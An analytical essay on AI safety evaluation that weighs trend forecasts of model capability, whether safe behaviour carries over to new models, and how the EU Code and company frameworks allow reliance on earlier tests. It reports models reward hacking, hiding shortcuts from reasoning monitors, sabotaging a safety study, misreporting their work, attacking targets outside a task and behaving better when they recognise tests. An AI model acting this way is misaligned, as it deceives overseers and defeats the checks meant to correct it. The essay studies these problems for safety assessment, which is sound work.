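An error statistician would start with the claim that OpenAI's models would stay below 13 hours 25 minutes if the trend held. The bootstrap checked this claim for some errors. METR says it computed its confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, single tasks and repeated attempts. This shows how much the result might change with a different sample of similar tasks, but not how much progress might vary from one model to the next or what would happen if METR chose another kind of task.

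The new task suite accidentally tested the second point. It lowered the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes is dated 60 days earlier and doubled every 89 days, it reaches between 12 and 15 hours during April 2026. METR's worst-case figure then becomes an ordinary projection. The claim that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours was safer because it left a margin for such mistakes.

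The claim without the condition passed a much weaker test. Past time horizons would have been the same whether or not OpenAI was about to make a breakthrough, so they could not have shown the claim was wrong. OpenAI's answers to METR's questions might have, because honest answers would have revealed a planned huge increase in compute. These assurances were therefore the main evidence about whether the trend was about to break, and METR had not verified them.

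The later results add only a little. If we count the forecast as one success, a method that failed half the time would have produced it half the time. The claim that METR's method fails less than 50 per cent of the time therefore has a severity of 0.5.

A Bayesian can combine the two claims. Let B be a trend break and A be a model with a horizon above 20 hours. Then

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B).

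Suppose the probability of exceeding 20 hours is 1 per cent without a break and 50 per cent with one.

| Probability of a break within six months | Probability of exceeding 20 hours | The same, if exceeding it without a break were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5.9 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 15.7 per cent | 15 per cent |

Unless breaks in the trend are very rare, nearly all the risk comes from them, and improving the bootstrap would hardly reduce it. METR deliberately gave no probability for a break. AISI's experience suggests that 2 per cent is too low. If trends failed in 22 per cent of such comparisons, two failures out of two would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which they probably aren't. Cyber tasks may also be less regular than software tasks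 in general.

The 50 per cent could also be too high, because many breaks are mild. If a doubling time shortens from eight months to 4.7, the horizon after six months is 1.44 times what the old trend predicted. The step from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours is a factor of 1.49, just enough to cover a break of that size. A Bayesian would therefore need to know how large breaks tend to be as well as how often they happen, but very few breaks are on record.

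Norton would ask what fact makes it reasonable to extend the line. "Time horizons have doubled every few months" describes past models and gives no reason why the next one should follow the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from 2026, argues that progress sped up because developers were using a fast-growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep growing as quickly. If this is right, the extrapolation is justified only while the share keeps growing fast, a condition that the line on the graph does not show.

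METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that another fact behind the trend may no longer hold. For most of the years the trend covers, people did nearly all the research that produced each new model. If AI now does a substantial part of it, each model affects how soon the next one arrives, and the old rate of progress is a poor guide. The best basis for a six-month forecast about OpenAI would have been knowledge of its plans, such as how much compute it would use and whether it had found a better way to train models. OpenAI had that knowledge and shared some of it with METR in confidence. On Norton's account, METR's inference could be good if that information was true and sufficient, but the public could not know whether it was.

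### From "if the trend holds" to a decision

METR clearly stated its condition, and its claim that the risk is low if trends hold may well have been correct. But a regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI continue needs to know whether the risk is actually low, and the trends might not hold. The regulator therefore needs either evidence that a break in the trends is improbable or a way to notice one before it does harm.

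The condition also has to be definite. If people can call any surprising model a trend break after the event, the conditional forecast can never be shown wrong. METR's exclusion of "exceptional" breakthroughs and "particularly large" increases in compute leaves some room for this. Larkfield could avoid it by basing the condition on things it controls, such as using no more than 10²⁶ operations and no new training method before the next test. It would then know at once if it had broken the condition. It would still have to watch for causes it controls less directly, such as its own models making its researchers faster.

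Evaluators can notice a break in the trend early only if their test still works on the models that cause it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

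Using the trend to fill in for a failed measurement is reasonable as a Bayesian prior, but it can't help to detect a break. A new measurement is supposed to show whether the trend still holds, and if testers use the trend in its place, a model that has broken away from the trend will look normal.

METR has since changed its methods. In September 2026, it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 using five difficult tasks and asked directly whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's research. In November, it extended its time-horizon tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found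 none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the update's title that the relevant abilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". This leaves forecasters with less warning of a break in the trend at a time when they need more.

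## Whether evidence of safe behaviour carries over to a new model

Larkfield also wants to claim that Heron 2 will take the forbidden shortcut in at most 1 per cent of office tasks, because Heron 1 took it in 5 of 500. Training loss, benchmark scores and time horizons are little help here because they measure what a model can do, and a more capable model might take shortcuts more or less often.

### Why propensities lack a scaling law like the one for loss

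Developers try to raise most abilities with every release, and extra compute usually helps. How often a model takes shortcuts depends more on what its later training happened to reward. In reinforcement learning, a program often scores each attempt, and a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. Suppose one of Larkfield's training tasks is to write a report, and the scoring program checks only that a file with the right name exists. If Heron 2 saves an empty file with that name, it gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to do something similar again. Larkfield can't work out from Heron 2's size or compute how many of its training tasks have such loopholes.

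A larger model need not behave better or worse than a smaller one. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, the organisers of the 2025 competition in which attackers got past AI safeguards more than 60,000 times found little connection between a model's size or ability and its resistance to attack. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, however, reports a harmful effect of training that was stronger in the larger model. After researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, the models' rate of cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent.

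Researchers have fitted power laws that relate misbehaviour to the number of attempts on a single model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) fits one such law and cites another from 2024, in which the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably as attackers keep trying. Neither law predicts a new model's behaviour from its compute, whereas the Chinchilla formula does predict a new model's loss that way.

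OpenAI's recent models illustrate the difference. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 but change the reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

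OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes these findings from the system card, OpenAI's document about the model's tests. If OpenAI kept to its plan, the recovery came from post-training, which a scaling law for pretraining does not cover.

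### Small changes in training with wide effects

A propensity can shift during a single training run, so a test result may not hold even for a later checkpoint. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small, and Google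 did not use it for any product.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a 10 per cent fall in shortcuts, although they had become 26 per cent more common.

Retraining a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on largely unrelated tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, and its tips for making money all involved theft or violence. In a later experiment, training a model to use 19th-century names for birds led it to express 19th-century views about women.

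In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage the safety study by writing a weaker tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the instructions during training said cheating was allowed, the model still cheated but was much less likely to deceive or sabotage.

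In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic got a narrower result when they trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that they would grade its answer and let it see the grader.

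These experiments used training that no developer would choose for a product, so they do not show how often ordinary post-training has such effects. But they undermine the inference that Heron Desk, the customer service version, will behave like Heron 1 because Larkfield made only small changes. The effects of a narrow change spread to almost everything the model did in one experiment and stayed within graded tasks in another, and nobody has a well-tested theory that predicts which will happen.

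In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers gave the pretrained versions of two Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly on tests of alignment dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating. If the same were true of Heron models, Larkfield could keep its fine-tuning data fixed and have some reason to expect similar behaviour from a new model. But the researchers warn that their finding may not apply to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini. The experiment also doesn't show that the same fine-tuning would have the same effect on a larger base model.

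### Behaviour from one release to the next

Larkfield could answer that real releases have been steadier than these experiments suggest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models used forbidden methods in simulated cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives similar rates for three successive OpenAI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this "cheating" without implying that the models meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic's figures, summarised in the online digest *Reward Hacking*, show an improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview on programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

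| Older and newer model | Behaviour | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Cheating in cyber tasks | 14.1 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating in cyber tasks | 11.4 per cent | 12.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible programming problems | 45.0 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| The same two models | The same, when told not to cheat | 37.5 per cent | 20.0 per cent |
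| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Simulated attacks on targets outside the task | 6.3 per cent | 29.2 per cent |

The rates in the first two rows are consistent with no change. AISI ran 475 tests on GPT-5.4, and if it tested the other models about as often, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.7 percentage points. Claude's improvement may be part of a longer trend. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic again reported better alignment when it released that model in July 2026.

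The last row is from a different AISI test, in which a model could attack other people's software projects to complete its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports these figures, and also reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The newer model therefore behaved better than the older one in the coding simulation but much worse on the AISI test. A regulator who had only the coding result would have had no sign of the rise in attacks.

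A developer's models can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. The security company Gray Swan publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios where an AI agent can cheat. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, the highest rate given in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers with up to 15 tries succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Knowing that Google made a model is therefore little help in predicting how it will behave on a particular test.

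Measured cheating rates also depend on which test is used. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs but had a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. If Larkfield measured Heron 1 with one test and Heron 2 with the other, it could mistake a difference between tests for a change in behaviour.

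The public record probably makes behaviour look more stable than it is, because developers can hold back models that behave badly. Anyone comparing only OpenAI's released models would see GPT-6 Astra followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, with similar results on most alignment tests, and would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. That decision protected customers, but Larkfield's claim is about whatever model its training produces, including one it might later decide not to release. Such a model can still do harm inside the company or escape its controls. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models it never planned to release.

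### Models that recognise tests

Some of the improvement between releases may come from models getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model had shown this awareness in about 13 per cent of tests, for instance by telling the testers, which was much more often than earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

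A model can recognise that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic found signs of this recognition in Claude Mythos's internal activity in 29 per cent of test sessions, according to the company blog remio. This figure and the earlier one come from different methods, so they don't show that recognition doubled. But OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes it as much higher in Google's new model. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon reasoned against tampering with a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, on the grounds that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason would not apply if the model thought no researcher was watching.

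If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose Larkfield claims that Heron 1 takes the shortcut in less than 2 per cent of ordinary office tasks. If Heron 1 never recognises a test, 5 shortcuts in 500 test tasks give this claim a severity of 0.93. The severity is lower if the model recognises some of the tasks as tests and never takes the shortcut in those.

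| Share of test tasks that Heron 1 recognises | Rate the test would show if the true rate were 2 per cent | Severity of "below 2 per cent in ordinary use" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 per cent | 0.93 |
| 13 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 0.87 |
| 29 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 0.71 |
| 50 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 0.38 |
| 75 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.04 |

A Bayesian would also trust the result less. In the earlier calculation, Heron 1's pass raised the probability that Heron 2 would be safe from 0.5 to 0.82. If an unsafe Heron 1 would recognise half of such tests and pass those as often as a safe model would, the pass raises that probability only to 0.62.

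The claim about Heron 2 is also weak because Heron 2 may recognise tests more often than Heron 1 did. Suppose both models avoid the shortcut whenever they recognise a test. Heron 1 takes the shortcut in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks and recognises half of its tests, so it takes the shortcut in 1 per cent of tests. Heron 2 takes it in 4 per cent of ordinary tasks but recognises three-quarters of its tests, so its test result is also 1 per cent. Larkfield predicted no change, and the new test seems to confirm this, although the rate in ordinary use has doubled. A long record of such successful predictions would not show that safe behaviour carries over from one model to the next.

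Larkfield can't apply a fixed correction, because recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* warns of the opposite effect in some models, and Hacker Opus behaved worst when it recognised that it would be graded.

Developers can investigate the effect by suppressing the internal activity that goes with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement. Mowshowitz suspects that Claude Opus 5's record scores mostly show that it is "the best test taker". Anthropic's result is the best reply to this suspicion, though it comes from a different model. Developers may also need to repeat the check for every release, since *Eval Awareness is Becoming a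 Problem* argues that recognition emerges during training and does not just come from a few badly designed tasks.

### Forecasting the rare behaviour of a single model

Even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents when millions of people use a model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. Before releasing Heron 1, Larkfield would therefore want to know about behaviour too rare to appear in 500 tasks. Estimating how often such behaviour occurs also requires extrapolation, but from a small number of requests to a large number made to the same model.

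Jones and colleagues developed a method for this. A model's answers vary when it receives the same request repeatedly, so a request that usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these grow predictably with the number of requests:

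−ln Q(n) = K/nᶜ.

Only one request in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), and K and c are constants. The researchers estimate K and c from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula has the same shape as the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with the number of requests in place of compute.

Suppose Larkfield tests Heron 1 with 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The left side of the formula therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 3.9 when n is 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should then have about a 2 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, even though Larkfield may not have seen any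 harmful answers in its test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. Their forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, made from samples of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the requests did so 72 per cent of the time.

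*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also covers propensities such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used a small sample of these instructions to forecast the highest probability of an unsafe choice under any of them. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instructions in the sample had made the unsafe choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

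These forecasts are far from exact, but they have better support than a claim about Heron 2. The model's weights stay the same, so the constants describe a fixed system. The researchers drew the small and large samples from the same source, which makes the requests exchangeable by design. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the formula's shape, at least under fairly general conditions. The researchers could also check the forecasts against samples up to 1,000 times as large.

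None of this applies to Heron 2 before it exists, because K and c would describe Heron 1 and further training can change both. Once Larkfield had a post-trained checkpoint of Heron 2, it could estimate them again from a modest number of requests. The method would then save a great deal of testing, but Larkfield would still have to test the new model.

Even for Heron 1, the forecast assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The assumption also fails if Heron 1 can tell test requests from real ones, because its elicitation probabilities will differ between the two. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past users' requests. This would make the sample more representative and probably make the tests harder for the model to recognise.

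## How safety rules let developers rely on earlier tests

Safety rules have to specify how much testing a developer may skip on a new model because it has already tested a similar one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has detailed rules on this. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. But a developer can skip some of the outside scrutiny if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

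Developers apply these labels to one risk at a time. Heron Desk, Larkfield's customer service version of Heron 1, might count as similarly safe for chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### Choosing the reference model

A reference model must meet three requirements:

1. The developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. A model that went on the market before the Code's publication needs none of this.
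2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Without the exception for older models, developers would have had no reference models when the Code began. But the exception also lets a developer clear a new model by comparing it with one that nobody has fully assessed. The main evidence for the older model may be that people have used it without a known disaster, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a model would cause one disaster every ten years on average. The chance of none in its first year is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, so after a year without one, the claim that disasters are rarer than this has a severity of only about 0.10.

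The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, but a developer can have all of a model's weights without knowing how it behaves. Anthropic, for example, had to suppress part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to find out how much its good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

### What each condition could expose

The new model must then meet three conditions. One is that the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The developer has to look for such scenarios systematically, using sources such as incident reports and information about similar models. This search could show that people will use the new model differently. If Heron Desk can log in to customers' computers and Heron 1 could not, Larkfield should foresee new kinds of misuse. But the search can't reveal a danger that nobody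 has imagined.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on "light-weight" benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. Developers may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The benchmarks can only be run on a trained model, so Larkfield can't use this rule to clear Heron 2 before training it, and the finished Heron 2 will almost certainly score too high. The rule is more useful for variants such as Heron Desk. As in Daniel Steel's answer to the extrapolator's circle, a little knowledge of the new model makes the old results a better guide to it.

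But light benchmarks can easily miss a real gain. Suppose Larkfield uses ten benchmarks of 200 questions each, and both models have a true success rate of 40 per cent on all of them. Heron Desk would almost always score higher on at least one by chance, so Larkfield needs some tolerance. If it lets the new model score up to 10 percentage points higher, an equally able model will pass all ten benchmarks about 83 per cent of the time. But a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent on the cyber benchmark will also pass it about half the time. With 5,000 questions per benchmark, Larkfield could reduce the tolerance to 2 points, clear equally able models about as often, and almost never miss the stronger one, but the benchmarks would no longer be very light.

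Finally, there must be no known differences between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. This is the most important condition for Heron Desk, because the benchmarks measure only ability and retraining can easily change a model's propensities. The condition could expose a difference that someone has already found, but a developer can also meet it by not looking for one. If Larkfield never gives Heron Desk the 500 office tasks, it won't know of any increase in forbidden shortcuts, whatever the true rate is. On Mayo's account, the claim that the rate has not risen would then have a severity of zero.

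The Code provides some protection against this. Developers must justify their use of the category in their report to the AI Office and leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. But they need not have compared the two models' behaviour. Even the general duty is to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves room to omit propensities.

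A comparison would not need to be large. If Heron Desk took the shortcut in 5 of the 500 tasks, the claim that its rate is below 3 per cent would have a severity of 0.997, provided that Heron Desk did not recognise the tasks as tests. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask developers to state which differences they looked for and how likely they were to find each one.

### Fewer outside checks

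A developer whose model qualifies does not have to appoint independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. The developer must still assess the model and report to the AI Office before release.

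These exemptions mostly remove outsiders, who are best placed to find differences the developer doesn't know about. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found the rise in GPT-6 Astra's attacks, which OpenAI's coding simulation did not show. GPT-6 Astra was probably too large an advance to qualify for the exemptions, but a variant could differ from its parent in the same way.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it is more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Suppose Larkfield has cleared 20 customer versions by comparing them with Heron 1, and a researcher shows that Heron 1 can help someone make a chemical weapon. Larkfield can then no longer rely on the comparison for any of the 20 versions. Even during the six months, the Code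 separately requires Larkfield to act if the versions' own risks are unacceptable, and a danger in Heron 1 is good evidence of the same danger in models made from it.

The Code is also unclear about whether a model that used the exemptions has "completed" the full assessment and can therefore serve as the next reference. If it can, small increases may add up. If ten successive versions after Heron 1 each scored 2 points higher than the last, the tenth would score 20 points above Heron 1, though no single increase looked important. Larkfield could detect the total increase by comparing every version directly with Heron 1.

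### A safety margin without a number

The Code also requires a safety margin whenever a developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, even if the developer uses no reference model. The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk (such as gains in capability after the assessment), safeguards that fail, and errors in the assessment itself. The European Commission gives poor elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples of what to consider when allowing for assessment errors.

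Larkfield could turn this into a figure. Suppose outside testers have checked three of its past break-in results and got scores 4, 6 and 11 points higher by using better tools. Suppose also that improved tools have never added more than 8 points after a release. With a threshold of 50 per cent, Larkfield could subtract 11 and 8 and treat any score of 31 or more as over the threshold. Three past errors are little evidence, since the next error has a 1 in 4 chance of being the largest yet if all four are exchangeable. But a regulator could check this calculation more easily than a developer's claim that its margin is "appropriate", the word the Code uses.

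Developers who sign the Code must make successor claims too. For risks with defined tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Each report must also describe how models may change over the next six months and under what conditions the case for safety would no longer hold. The Code does not explicitly require developers to score these forecasts later. If the AI Office scored them, it would build the record of accuracy that the safety margin is supposed to reflect.

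### When companies test again

Company frameworks once set numerical thresholds for retesting. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, so using three times as much compute three times as efficiently counts as a ninefold increase.

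The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes similar rules. From October 2024, the company called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. The limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. An earlier version also called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. If the buffer is larger than the gap between tests, a model that passes should still be safe when the next test is due.

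Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same update. It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and it admitted that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, requires a risk report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model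 "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no fixed compute trigger or numerical buffer.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies mainly on measured changes to decide whether a model needs a new assessment. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for safety. Staff compare the new version's general benchmark scores and other features with those of the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. Small gains therefore add up until they count as material, which prevents the gradual drift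 that the EU Code may allow.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It may lower these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. The April 2026 update added a lower set of "tracked" levels in some areas. One weakness is that only a more capable version can trigger another full assessment, so a change in propensity alone would not trigger one.

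OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents it uses only internally. For smaller updates, OpenAI looks for "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If a parent model did not cross the "High" threshold, models fine-tuned from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. Like the EU's condition about known differences, this rule depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for such changes.

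| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A new model, a material change, or six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | An "appropriate" margin |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significant gain in capability or risk | No fixed figure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new frontier model, or a material gain that could undermine the case for safety | Adjustable alert thresholds |
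| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a significant change in capability or conditions of use | Performance levels that indicate a threshold may be near |

Each way of deciding when to retest can miss some changes. A compute trigger is easy to check and can be applied before anyone tests the new model, but it may miss gains from better tools or post-training. A time limit catches slow changes but not a sudden jump between scheduled tests. Comparing scores measures the change itself, but only if the tests can detect it. Larkfield could retest whenever any of the three limits is reached, so that a failure of one would matter less.

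### The dispute over reliance

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can't reliably forecast the capabilities of future models. They also think evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. If they are right, a low score for Heron 1 is a poor reason to skip tests of Heron 2, and a buffer based on that score may be too small.

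Defenders of relying on earlier tests answer that developers can't fully retest everything. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. If Larkfield updated Heron Desk every two weeks, it would release two more versions before it finished testing the first. Repeating old tests also takes resources away from better ones, as Anthropic found with its three-month limit. OpenAI deals with this by running automated tests on every model its framework covers and investigating some in more depth. Defenders add that developers who keep a safety margin and test often don't need precise forecasts, because the gain between two tests only has to be smaller than the margin.

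But the claim that the next gain will be smaller than the margin is itself a forecast. AISI's estimates of progress in cyber ability failed twice, and Anthropic could not say with confidence how large a buffer it needed. Barnett and Thiergart therefore have the better case when a developer greatly increases scale or adopts a new method. Defenders have the better case when a variant's training differs only slightly, as long as someone briefly tests the variant's behaviour as well as its abilities.

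The rules largely follow this division, since none of them would let Larkfield release Heron 2 as a major new model based on Heron 1's results alone. But an assessment before release comes too late to inform decisions about whether to train the model or how to guard its weights, and it may come after the developer's own staff have begun using the model. Developers still have to rely on successor claims for these earlier decisions.

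### How much severity to demand

A developer that relies on earlier tests can make two errors. It can clear a dangerous model, or it can spend money and time on a full assessment of a safe one. Suppose the assessment would reveal any danger in time to prevent the harm. Judged by expected cost alone, skipping it is reasonable only if

p × H < K,

where p is the probability that the new model is dangerous, H is the cost of the harm, and K is the cost of the assessment, including delay. Suppose the assessment costs $2 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, one of the levels at which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts damage from a single incident as severe. Larkfield should then skip the assessment only if p is below 0.2 per cent. If the harm would cost only $20 million, the limit is 10 per cent.

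These limits require very different amounts of evidence. To show with a severity of 0.95 that fewer than 10 per cent of comparable versions are dangerous, Larkfield would need 29 versions, all of them safe. For 0.2 per cent, it would need 1,497. No developer is likely to have that many comparable versions. When the possible harm is very large, a record of safe versions therefore can't justify skipping the assessment, and Larkfield would need evidence about the new model itself.

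A developer that pays for the assessment but not for all of the harm has a reason to accept tests that are not severe enough. If Larkfield expected to bear only a tenth of the $1 billion, it could, by its own calculation, accept a risk of 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. This is a good reason for regulators, rather than developers, to set the required standard.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a success rate of 5 per cent on some dangerous tasks would be unacceptable, and Heron Desk fails all ten tasks that Larkfield gives it. Larkfield can release the model if critics must prove that it is dangerous, because they have no successes to point to. But if Larkfield must prove that the rate is below 5 per cent, it has to keep testing, because its evidence has a severity of only 0.40.

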